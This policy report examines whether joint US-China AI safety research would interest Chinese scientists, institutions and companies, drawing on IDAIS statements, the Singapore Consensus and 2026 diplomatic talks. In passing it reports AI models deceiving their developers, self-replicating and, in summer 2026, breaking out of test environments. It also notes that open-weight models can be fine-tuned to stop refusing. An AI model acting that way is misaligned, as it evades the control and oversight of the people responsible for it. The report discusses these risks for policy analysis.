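# Joint AI safety research as a benefit to Chinese scientists and AI companies

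## What joint AI safety research is and who would take part in it

Joint AI safety research is technical work that scientists from different countries do together on the dangers of artificial intelligence. The United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and some proposals for reducing the risks would include Chinese scientists and companies in this research. The work might cover alignment, model testing, or ways to keep a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Supporters usually hope that taking part would be valuable enough to China to make Beijing or Chinese developers more willing to accept limits or take precautions.

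People respond to that hope in three ways. Some say Chinese scientists want this work and would welcome partners. Others say the offer is worth little, because Chinese developers are already close to the frontier and anyone can read most safety research for free. Still others object that safety research often makes models more useful, so sharing it would strengthen a rival.

In this report, research is joint only if researchers from both sides work on one technical project, with shared experiments, code or data. Two laboratories that study the same problem separately are not doing joint research, and neither are scientists who sign the same open letter. Coordination means agreeing on a goal and pursuing it separately, collaboration means doing the work together, and cooperation covers both.

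An example of coordination is US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's November 2026 plan to swap "best practices" with China for testing advanced models before release. Each side would then test its own models. The nearest example of collaboration is the joint exercises that national AI safety institutes have run without China, in which teams from different countries test the same model and compare results. These institutes are government bodies that several countries have set up to study and test advanced models. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) recounts that the international network of these institutes left China out at its start.

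Chinese scientists advised on the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads, and a researcher from a Chinese organisation helped write it. The contributors collaborated on a review of existing evidence but did not run experiments together.

### Alignment, evaluation and safeguards

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers work on training methods and on ways to tell whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well elsewhere. Chinese groups already work on alignment, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, points to their comprehensive surveys of methods for keeping systems aligned as they grow more capable.

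Evaluation measures what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. When evaluators test for dangerous abilities, they try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. SALAD-Bench, a Chinese test set, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

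Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with serious harm. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor for misuse and limit who gets access. Monitoring and access limits stop working once a company releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. A determined user can also train the model to stop refusing.

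The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials have often used it for something quite different from the subjects above. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to do safety or security evaluations, but mainly to keep politically sensitive content out of AI-generated answers. An American and a Chinese official could therefore agree to cooperate on "AI safety" and have different subjects in mind.

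### The Chinese participants

The best-known Chinese voices on extreme AI risk are professors, many of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), heads a Tsinghua institute whose undergraduate programme supplies graduates to many of China's leading AI start-ups. He is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. Xue Lan runs Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI and chaired an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's centre for international security. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, is dean of the university's institute for AI industry research, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's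 China's AI Safety Institute?*

The most prominent figure outside Tsinghua is Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. He also directs a Beijing municipal institute that, according to the Carnegie Endowment, "appears to" evaluate Chinese models for safety. Scientists like these run laboratories, supervise students, and have officials who listen to them. They cannot give a foreign partner access to a company's unreleased model or make commitments for a ministry.

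The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is better suited to be a technical partner because it has its own engineers and builds and tests models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the laboratory's risk mitigation strategy and its published evaluation results on frontier risks, including some work done with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the apparent counterpart to Western safety institutes, launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a quasi-governmental research institute. The launch mostly gave existing organisations a common name. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) had already listed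 most of the eventual members, based on a search of open sources for government-linked Chinese institutions doing work like that of the US and UK institutes.

Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* describes CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, and suggests that the government either had not settled its approach or preferred to leave things as they were. A few months later, the Carnegie Endowment discussed who might form a secretariat if one were created, and judged that CnAISDA's main function was engagement abroad. Both accounts date from 2025, and the association may have become more developed since. As they describe it, CnAISDA could host a meeting or sign a statement, but a foreign institute that wanted to run an experiment would in practice work with one of its members.

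Other organizations handle standards and safety commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT helps to run, gathers voluntary safety commitments from companies. The standards committee TC260 writes China's national standards on cybersecurity, including the technical requirements that regulators use when they vet generative AI services. Nobody may adopt a better test that a research team publishes, but companies that want to operate in China have a strong reason to run it if it enters a TC260 standard.

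The main Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Tencent, control the unreleased models, training data, computing power and usage records that researchers need for experiments on frontier models. Foreign researchers can study an open-weight Chinese model without asking anyone, but they need the developer's cooperation to study how training produced a particular behaviour or to test a model before release.

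Intermediary organisations connect these groups to each other and to foreigners. Concordia AI, besides its work with the Shanghai laboratory, supplied the researcher on the International AI Safety Report's writing team. The Safe AI Forum, a Western nonprofit, organises the IDAIS meetings. They are useful because people on both sides will talk to them, though neither has a frontier model or any official authority.

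### One offer, several audiences

So many people work on different parts of joint research that asking whether "China" would value it is not very informative. American and Chinese teams could, for example, build a shared test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

- A professor might see co-authors, a publication and good training for students, at the cost of some months' work.
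- A company would have to lend engineers and possibly an unreleased model. It might get a test it would otherwise have to build itself, or a bad result just before a launch.
- A ministry gets no publication and sells no model. It might like being treated as an equal by Washington, or it might see foreigners looking for weak points in Chinese technology.

These are guesses about incentives, but public statements give them some support. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." In September 2026, the Foreign Ministry rejected calls from American AI companies for slower development and warned against spreading panic, according to Guancha (观察者网) in *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). The two statements are two years apart and answer different questions. Still, Yao would probably be more receptive than the ministry to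 a proposal based on fear of losing control of AI.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese experts behind CnAISDA were also motivated by the chance to join the international conversation. It reports that the founding of the British and American institutes in late 2023 prompted this well-connected group to seek a Chinese counterpart. Participation itself seems to have been a large part of the benefit for them, whatever research came out of it.

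### Research as an inducement

A proposal can offer research as a benefit with or without conditions. A conditional offer lets China join certain projects in exchange for accepting measures to reduce risk, such as a cap on the size of training runs or some form of inspection. An unconditional offer relies on the research itself to reduce risk, on the theory that developers who know how to make a model safe at low cost will mostly do so.

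The familiar precedent for the conditional kind is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which offered help to weaker states. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the treaty promised them cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology. This help was valuable because many of these states had no nuclear industry and little prospect of building one alone.

Joint research is harder to offer to a near-peer such as China than to a country with no AI industry. An offer is worth only what it adds to what the recipient would have anyway, and China would have a lot anyway from its own laboratories and from published papers. China could also use what it learns to compete, which a country with no AI industry could not, so the giver has more to lose. But China has methods, test results and models of its own to bring, and a project in which both sides contribute is closer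 to a trade than to aid.

Safety research is also hard to bargain with. If the US government fears an engineered pandemic, it should want Chinese models to refuse to help create one whether or not Beijing has conceded anything, so a threat to withhold the method for making them refuse would not be very believable. Xue Lan was the lead drafter of a paper in which several Chinese institutions described AI safety as a global public good. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably argue that access to a public good does not normally require concessions.

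### What the two governments have agreed

Diplomats call talks between governments track 1 and talks between scholars, former officials or companies track 2. Track 1 talks on AI have been rare. American and Chinese officials held the first in Geneva in May 2024, but they issued no joint statement and held no second round under President Biden. That November, though, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

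At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement. Former US officials argued for the talks because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese ministry could see the same argument as a reason to be cautious about the talks.

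In September the subject entered the trade negotiations when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's Commerce Ministry later called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent wanted protocols for AI agents that escape control and for attacks by non-state groups, the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

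Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the two sides agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

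It is uncertain whether the November round took place as a separate session. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, whose subjects he said included incident alerts, human control and the exchange of testing practices, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks but does not mention a separate dialogue session. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,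 Bessent says* (2026). On 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the round as scheduled for that month.

Joint research does not appear in Bessent's list, the two Xinhua reports, or Berkowitz's account of the White House's September fact sheet. The closest item is the exchange of testing practices, in which each country would still test its own models.

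## The case that Chinese scientists want it

Several of China's most respected computer scientists say in public that advanced AI could escape human control and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. People who believe this have a reason to want joint research even if it brings little prestige or diplomatic benefit. A working safety method would protect them no matter who invents it, and researchers are more likely to find one if more good laboratories are looking.

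Zeng Yi has been the bluntest, saying on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that scientists have no "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophic risk. Yao warned in 2025 that large models will deceive people once they become intelligent enough. Xue Lan, on the same panel as Zeng, complained that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be. These remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns for international limits on AI. MIRI chose the quotations to show that China is willing to talk. Most are about governance, and hardly any are about doing research with foreigners.

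Dong Ting of Tsinghua comes closer to that. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere should treat verifiable safety as "a collective scientific endeavor". Dong wants them to work out which capabilities need testing, what evidence a developer should produce before release, and how an outsider could check a model without seeing its weights (the trained parameters) or any trade secrets.

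In 2024 Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability, like a diagonal line on a graph. A year later he presented a five-level scale of general AI with matching safety standards, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue about the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Zhou's law shows that he takes safety seriously, but it would apply equally to a laboratory that worked alone, so it isn't evidence that he wants an American partner.

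### The five IDAIS meetings

The IDAIS statements are the most formal expression of these views. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Each of the five meetings so far has ended with a signed statement. Supporters compare the series to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Gardels recounts in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that Pugwash helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Pugwash worked mainly through discussion and advice to governments, and if IDAIS succeeded in the same way, it could matter a great deal without producing any joint research.

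**Oxford, October 2023.** The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the text of the first statement in both English and Chinese. The signatories wanted research on how to align AI with its designers' intent and social norms, make it robust against attackers and rare failures, and keep it under human control. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in the same proportion. They also wanted "a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions", with advances shared widely.

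Yao said at the time that scientists should "work together as a global community". Even so, the statement mostly asks for coordination, because national institutes that published their results could meet these requests without running experiments together. The Chinese text is slightly warmer toward joint work, using *xiezuo* (协作), which means collaboration, where the English has "concerted effort". Four people from Chinese institutions signed: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute.

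**Beijing, March 2024.** IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the clearest request for joint work. It lists things that no AI system should do, such as copy itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or deceive its makers about its abilities. The signatories wanted better tests for these behaviours, including automated evaluation, and wanted developers to show convincingly that their models would not cross the lines. Under the heading "Technical Collaboration", they asked for visiting researcher programmes, in-depth workshops and a stronger global technical network. Visiting researchers normally work in the host's laboratory on the host's problems, so these programmes would involve joint research.

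The number of Chinese signatories also grew to thirteen, by a count of the names in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The new signatories included Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, found "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines.

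In Venice in September 2024, the signatories proposed global funds for independent research on safety and verification, which should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. Verification methods would let a state check a developer's safety claims, and perhaps later check that another state is keeping an agreement. They could include audits, software logs or mechanisms built into chips. The signatories wanted international collaborations to develop these methods and test them by trying to defeat them.

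This seems to be the best argument for joint research in any of the five statements. If an American team invents a better alignment method, it can publish the method, and a Chinese company can use it without working with the team. But China has little reason to trust an inspection tool that only Americans have built and tested, and Americans would feel the same about a Chinese one. Both countries could use such a tool largely because both had helped make it. About a dozen people from Chinese institutions signed the statement, among them Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and researchers from Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

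The July 2025 Shanghai statement dealt with AI systems that deceive their developers or undermine attempts to control them. The signatories asked developers to test their models rigorously before and after release, and called for verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They also called for investment in "safe-by-design" systems, which are built to be safe from the start rather than corrected afterwards. In the summaries by IDAIS and Concordia AI, only the work on standards and verification is joint. Each country could fund safe-by-design research separately, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory announced its own reasoning model with extra safety training that same week.

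The fifteen Chinese signatories included two people from CAICT and a co-founder of the model developer Stepfun. Zhou Bowen attended but is not on IDAIS's list of signatories.

The fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, dealt with cyberattacks and biological misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin again signed the statement. The signatories warned that within a year, non-state groups with very limited resources would gain some abilities that only states had had before. They said the United States and China in particular had a responsibility to coordinate.

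On testing, though, they asked leading AI jurisdictions to build "domestic capacity" to evaluate models for dangerous cyber abilities. The official Chinese translation, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls this *zizhu* (自主) capacity, which suggests independence or self-reliance. The main recommendation, however, is more cooperative in Chinese than in English. Both versions say states should commit to prevention efforts, but only the Chinese says they should make those efforts together.

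The London signatories did want some international cooperation. They called arrangements between leading jurisdictions to share information about AI-enabled cyber threats "essential", and they also asked for coordinated screening of synthetic DNA orders. But for evaluation they recommended national testing, much as Bessent would in November.

Requests for joint research peaked in 2024. The shift in subject to cyberattacks may partly explain the decline. A careful test of whether a model can break into a power grid will produce knowledge about how to do it, so governments would hesitate to run one with a rival. Scientists who recommend national testing for cyberattacks may still want to collaborate on alignment. But the IDAIS statements from Beijing and Venice are better evidence that Chinese scientists want joint research than the London statement, which supports the claim only weakly.

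### What came of the statements

Little joint research has visibly followed. In March 2026 Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI and met Yao and other experts. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the event as a joint seminar with academic exchanges and discussions, but mentions no shared experiment, code or data.

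Yao and Xue Lan also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Bengio and others on managing extreme AI risks, though it was an argument about risk and policy rather than technical research.

Zeng Yi co-chairs the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, or AIR Net, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The network launched in 2025. According to AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), its members will meet regularly to advance collaborative research and scientific reports. Most members work at Chinese institutions. Others are in Germany, Brazil, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere, but none is listed at an American university or AI company. The network's first joint statement was about the duties of researchers. It could come to host real research projects, but with its current members it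 would connect China with Europe and the developing world more than with the United States.

A lack of joint projects doesn't prove that signatories aren't interested. Joint experiments need money, permission and usually visas, so a signatory can want one for years without getting it. Still, visiting researcher programmes are cheap compared with most of what IDAIS has asked for, and finding one that resulted from the Beijing statement would be reassuring.

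### Agreeing on a research agenda

Chinese and Western scientists have got further in agreeing on what research the world needs. In April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 participants from 11 countries, who produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin were on the eight-person committee that planned it and wrote the consultation draft. Other contributors included Zeng Yi, researchers from Tsinghua, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

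The contributors divided safety research into three areas:

- Assessing risk, for example by testing for dangerous abilities and making the measurements repeatable.
- Developing systems that are trustworthy to begin with, by specifying the right behaviour, building to that specification and checking the result.
- Controlling systems after release, through monitoring and the ability to intervene.

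They also explained why competitors might share some of the work. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on aviation safety information and standards, because a safety advance often gives little competitive edge and a crash hurts the whole industry. The contributors thought the same might be true of some verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations in AI. They gave thresholds for unacceptable risk as an early example, since a company may gain from telling its rivals where it would stop.

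A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). The Chinese role had grown since 2025. Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, held five of the fourteen seats on the steering committee, and another Concordia employee was one of three lead writers. Staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei also contributed, though none had been listed in 2025. No one from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent or Zhipu was listed in either year. All contributors took part as individuals, so their participation does not commit their employers to anything.

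The 2026 contributors made the stronger claim that agreeing on research priorities, and sharing much of what researchers learn, often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". They made an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and that exception could be large if the best safety experiments need access to unreleased models. They also urged leaders of the major AI powers to agree on research collaboration, which goes further than the London statement of a month earlier. Two Chinese scientists, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, backed both.

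A common agenda helps joint research because partners need to pick a problem before they can work on it. But a list that covers most of the field does little to help them choose. Contributors can also all agree that the world needs better evaluations without any of them offering to build one with someone else.

The International AI Safety Report required more sustained work. Besides the writer from Concordia, Zeng Yi sat on the expert panel for the 2025 edition and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. Independent experts, not governments, decide the content of each edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the experts kept full discretion over the latest edition, although 29 countries and three international bodies nominated panel members. The report has given Chinese and Western specialists some common vocabulary, and Chinese authors now use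 its categories in their policy proposals.

### What Chinese and American documents have in common

International statements are weak evidence of what people care about at home, since scientists sign them partly for a foreign audience. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by excluding international declarations. It uses 44 domestic documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models.

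Bilingual researchers read the documents line by line and tagged each relevant passage with the risk or governance method it discussed. This gave them 430 quotations, 241 of them Chinese. Two researchers then independently judged how far the two countries agreed on each topic, and settled their differences by discussion. They rated overlap as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement with important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

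| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
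| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on computing power and data; liability; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement on risks is about ordinary product quality. Agreement on dangerous capabilities, the focus of most proposals for joint safety research, is only moderate, and the details make it look weaker. CAICT tested whether models would help with hazardous chemicals, but it treated such help as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. An American evaluator would more often ask how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. China's standards committee TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard but removed the mention from a later draft.

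Siddiqui and colleagues recommended talks between governments on testing for national-security risks. They also recommended separate technical talks on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, which would be treated as matters of commercial product safety. They suggested that IDAIS discuss using AI to improve AI safety, a topic on which the two countries agreed strongly.

The table has several limitations. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently they coded the passages. Much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS and has an interest in finding common ground. The documents date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't reflect the growth in Chinese attention to loss of control and biological misuse since then. Even an accurate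 table would not show that either country wants joint research, because two countries can share a concern and each prefer to work on it alone.

### Xiao Qian's argument that politics is the obstacle

Supporters need to explain why so little joint research exists if Chinese scientists want it. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, gives the fullest Chinese answer in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She notes that experts already discuss many of the technical issues at IDAIS and in other track 2 talks, and concludes that the main obstacles are "less technical than political".

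Xiao published this in September 2026, after a summer of disputes between the United States and China over AI. American officials had accused Chinese firms of copying capabilities from US models, and Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies. A Chinese government database had reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned Claude internally. Xiao also criticises her own government because it called for substantive technical engagement but published no clear agenda for the talks, which left the United States to propose most of the topics.

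Her conditions for progress are fairly specific:

- Neither side should impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks.
- Both should tone down the habit of describing every development in AI as a move in a contest between them.
- Scientists need lasting room for technical exchange, including safe venues online or in third countries.

Xiao argues that safe venues matter because researchers fear that taking part in an honest technical discussion could hurt their employer or make it harder for them to travel. Scientists could use such venues to compare methods, disagree openly and "jointly examine difficult AI safety questions". She also proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to exchange experience as models develop. It could cover subjects such as evaluation methods, testing before release and incident reporting. She leaves open whether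 the group would only exchange experience or go on to real collaboration.

Her diagnosis is plausible, but the fact that experts already discuss this doesn't show that the technical obstacles are smaller. Some of the political difficulty exists because the technical work isn't finished. Dong's problem of checking a model without exposing its weights is technical, and a good solution would make politicians less nervous about letting the other side's scientists in.

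Xiao's account is also awkward for people who want to offer joint research as an inducement. If the offer were very attractive to Beijing, one might expect a well-placed Chinese expert to say what China would do in return. Xiao instead lists what both governments should do to make cooperation possible, and the first item would mostly restrain Washington, which uses such restrictions more. She may simply be describing what good talks require, but in her account joint research looks less like a reward for China than something both sides would have to make political sacrifices for.

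### A small group with good access

An obvious objection is that the same few people keep supplying this evidence. By a count of IDAIS's lists, about 25 people from Chinese institutions signed at least one of the first four statements, and seven of them work at Tsinghua. The organisers invite people who already worry about AI risk, and anyone who finds the draft alarmist can decline to sign, so the statements would show agreement even if most Chinese AI researchers were indifferent. Signing also takes little commitment. Signatories get a trip, good company and perhaps some influence, without having to lend an engineer or share a model.

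The group includes some less senior researchers, the sort who would do the experiments. The Shanghai signatories included research scientists from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, an assistant professor at Tsinghua and an associate professor at Fudan University. Company support is more limited. Zhipu, ByteDance and Stepfun each had at least one signatory across the first four meetings, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent had none.

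Supporters reply that numbers matter less than access, because in China a few trusted academics can take an idea to the country's top leaders. The Carnegie Endowment paper on CnAISDA, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), gives this some support by describing academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Xi has publicly praised Yao's scientific work.

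In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin says that many governments, "including China", have used IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. He names no policy, and as a founder of IDAIS he has an interest in the claim, though he is also in a position to know. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, says in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that the Oxford and Beijing statements informed official negotiations. "Informed" could mean anything from a briefing note to a change of position.

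The meetings themselves are better documented. By IDAIS's own account, Chinese officials met the scientists during the Beijing dialogue and "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. Around the Shanghai dialogue, Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and one of the Politburo's 24 members. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology.

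The most direct evidence comes from a less famous official, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at China's main economic planning agency. Concordia AI reports that at the World AI Conference that July, he called for international collaboration on frontier AI safety research. This is almost exactly what the scientists have asked for, and Huo works in the part of the government most concerned with growth. At the same conference, Zheng Nanning, an academician who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that AI systems that train themselves could exceed human control. Zheng had not spoken publicly on the subject before, which suggests that concern reaches beyond the regular signatories.

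Some of the scientists' language has also reached China's top leadership. In 2021 an advisory body led by Xue Lan published ethical norms that included a call to keep AI always under human control. Xi used nearly the same words at the World AI Conference in July 2026 and also spoke of measures to prevent loss of control. The similarity makes it hard to argue that the scientists are talking only to foreigners. It does not prove that Xue's committee persuaded Xi, since the phrase is a natural one and other officials had used it in between.

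It is less clear whether access leads to support for joint research. Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China's leaders were mainly interested in economic growth, and that the experts' international work had not yet led to rigorous safety testing of frontier models in China. They thought the government backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a part in global discussions. That motive slightly strengthens the case for joint research, which would give Beijing a part in a shared project whatever its leaders think about extinction. But a visible committee seat might satisfy Beijing about as well as a laboratory partnership.

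It would not be unusual for China's government to have different priorities from its scientists. In a 2026 international consultation with more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In the passages of his July speech that Xiao and MIRI quote, Xi asks for laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and a global governance framework, but not for joint research.

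## The case that the offer is worth little to China

Sceptics argue that Xi did not ask for joint research because China would gain little from it. Western researchers publish most of their safety work, and Chinese teams can repeat the experiments on Chinese models without giving anything in return. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, found the Shanghai AI Laboratory's test results on extreme risks similar to his own company's. If Clark is right, a good Chinese team can make considerable progress with published methods and its own experience.

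### What joint work adds to published research

In theory, a partner could supply several things that a published paper cannot: access to closed models, unpublished results, computing power, governments' knowledge of threats, tacit skill and standing. In practice, a Western partner could offer about half of these.

Access to closed models would probably be worth the most to a technical team. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of dispatches from that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, lists what evaluators of a frontier model need: saved copies of the model from different stages of training, records of its internal activity, details of its architecture, and the systems that train and run it. A paper about a closed model normally supplies none of this.

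But a Western partner is very unlikely to supply it either. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict even ordinary use of their products in China, according to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Brookings notes that the US government's testing centre has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre would presumably need the companies' consent to bring in a Chinese institute, and they have little reason to give it. More realistically, the partners could study an open-weight model, which Chinese researchers can already do alone, or each run the same test on their own models and compare results.

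Unpublished results are easier to share. Laboratories rarely write up failed methods and are careful about what they disclose after an accident. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot all broke out of test environments or acted outside the intended limits. Engineers at each company probably know more about their own incident than they have published and would like to know what the others found.

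Singer would have the two countries discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave, but not how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data. He would also bar them from sharing specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. With those limits, Chinese researchers would get useful advice but not the details that would save them the most work.

Chinese developers are short of computing power. Brookings reports a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Several people told Graylin and colleagues that American restrictions make Chinese models less safe, because a laboratory with few chips is more likely to skimp on testing. The argument is self-serving but plausible, since thorough tests use a lot of computing power.

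However, the US Commerce Department announced on 16 November that data centres anywhere in the world would need a US licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). A Western partner could still run shared tests on its own machines, which would help the project but wouldn't leave a Chinese company any better equipped.

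Governments also know things about would-be attackers that scientists don't. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes limited sharing of information about emerging threats and the best ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities. A timely warning could be extremely valuable to China, but officials can exchange warnings without joint research, so this adds little to the case for a shared project.

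The best answer to the sceptics is that joint research could teach tacit skill, the know-how people pick up by working next to someone who has it. For example, an experienced tester can often tell whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the tester asked badly. Sheehan observes that technical research on frontier safety has a longer history in the United States than in China. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's. A Western university could pass on some of this skill to a visiting researcher fairly cheaply, if the visitor could get a visa. But the advantage may not last. Sheehan thinks future breakthroughs in testing may just as well come from China, and Clark's remark suggests that the gap is already small in at least one area.

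A Western partner can also offer standing through co-authorship, invitations and shared credit. Professors care about this, but company leaders probably care less. Lawfare describes the heads of Chinese AI companies as quietly focused on building tools.

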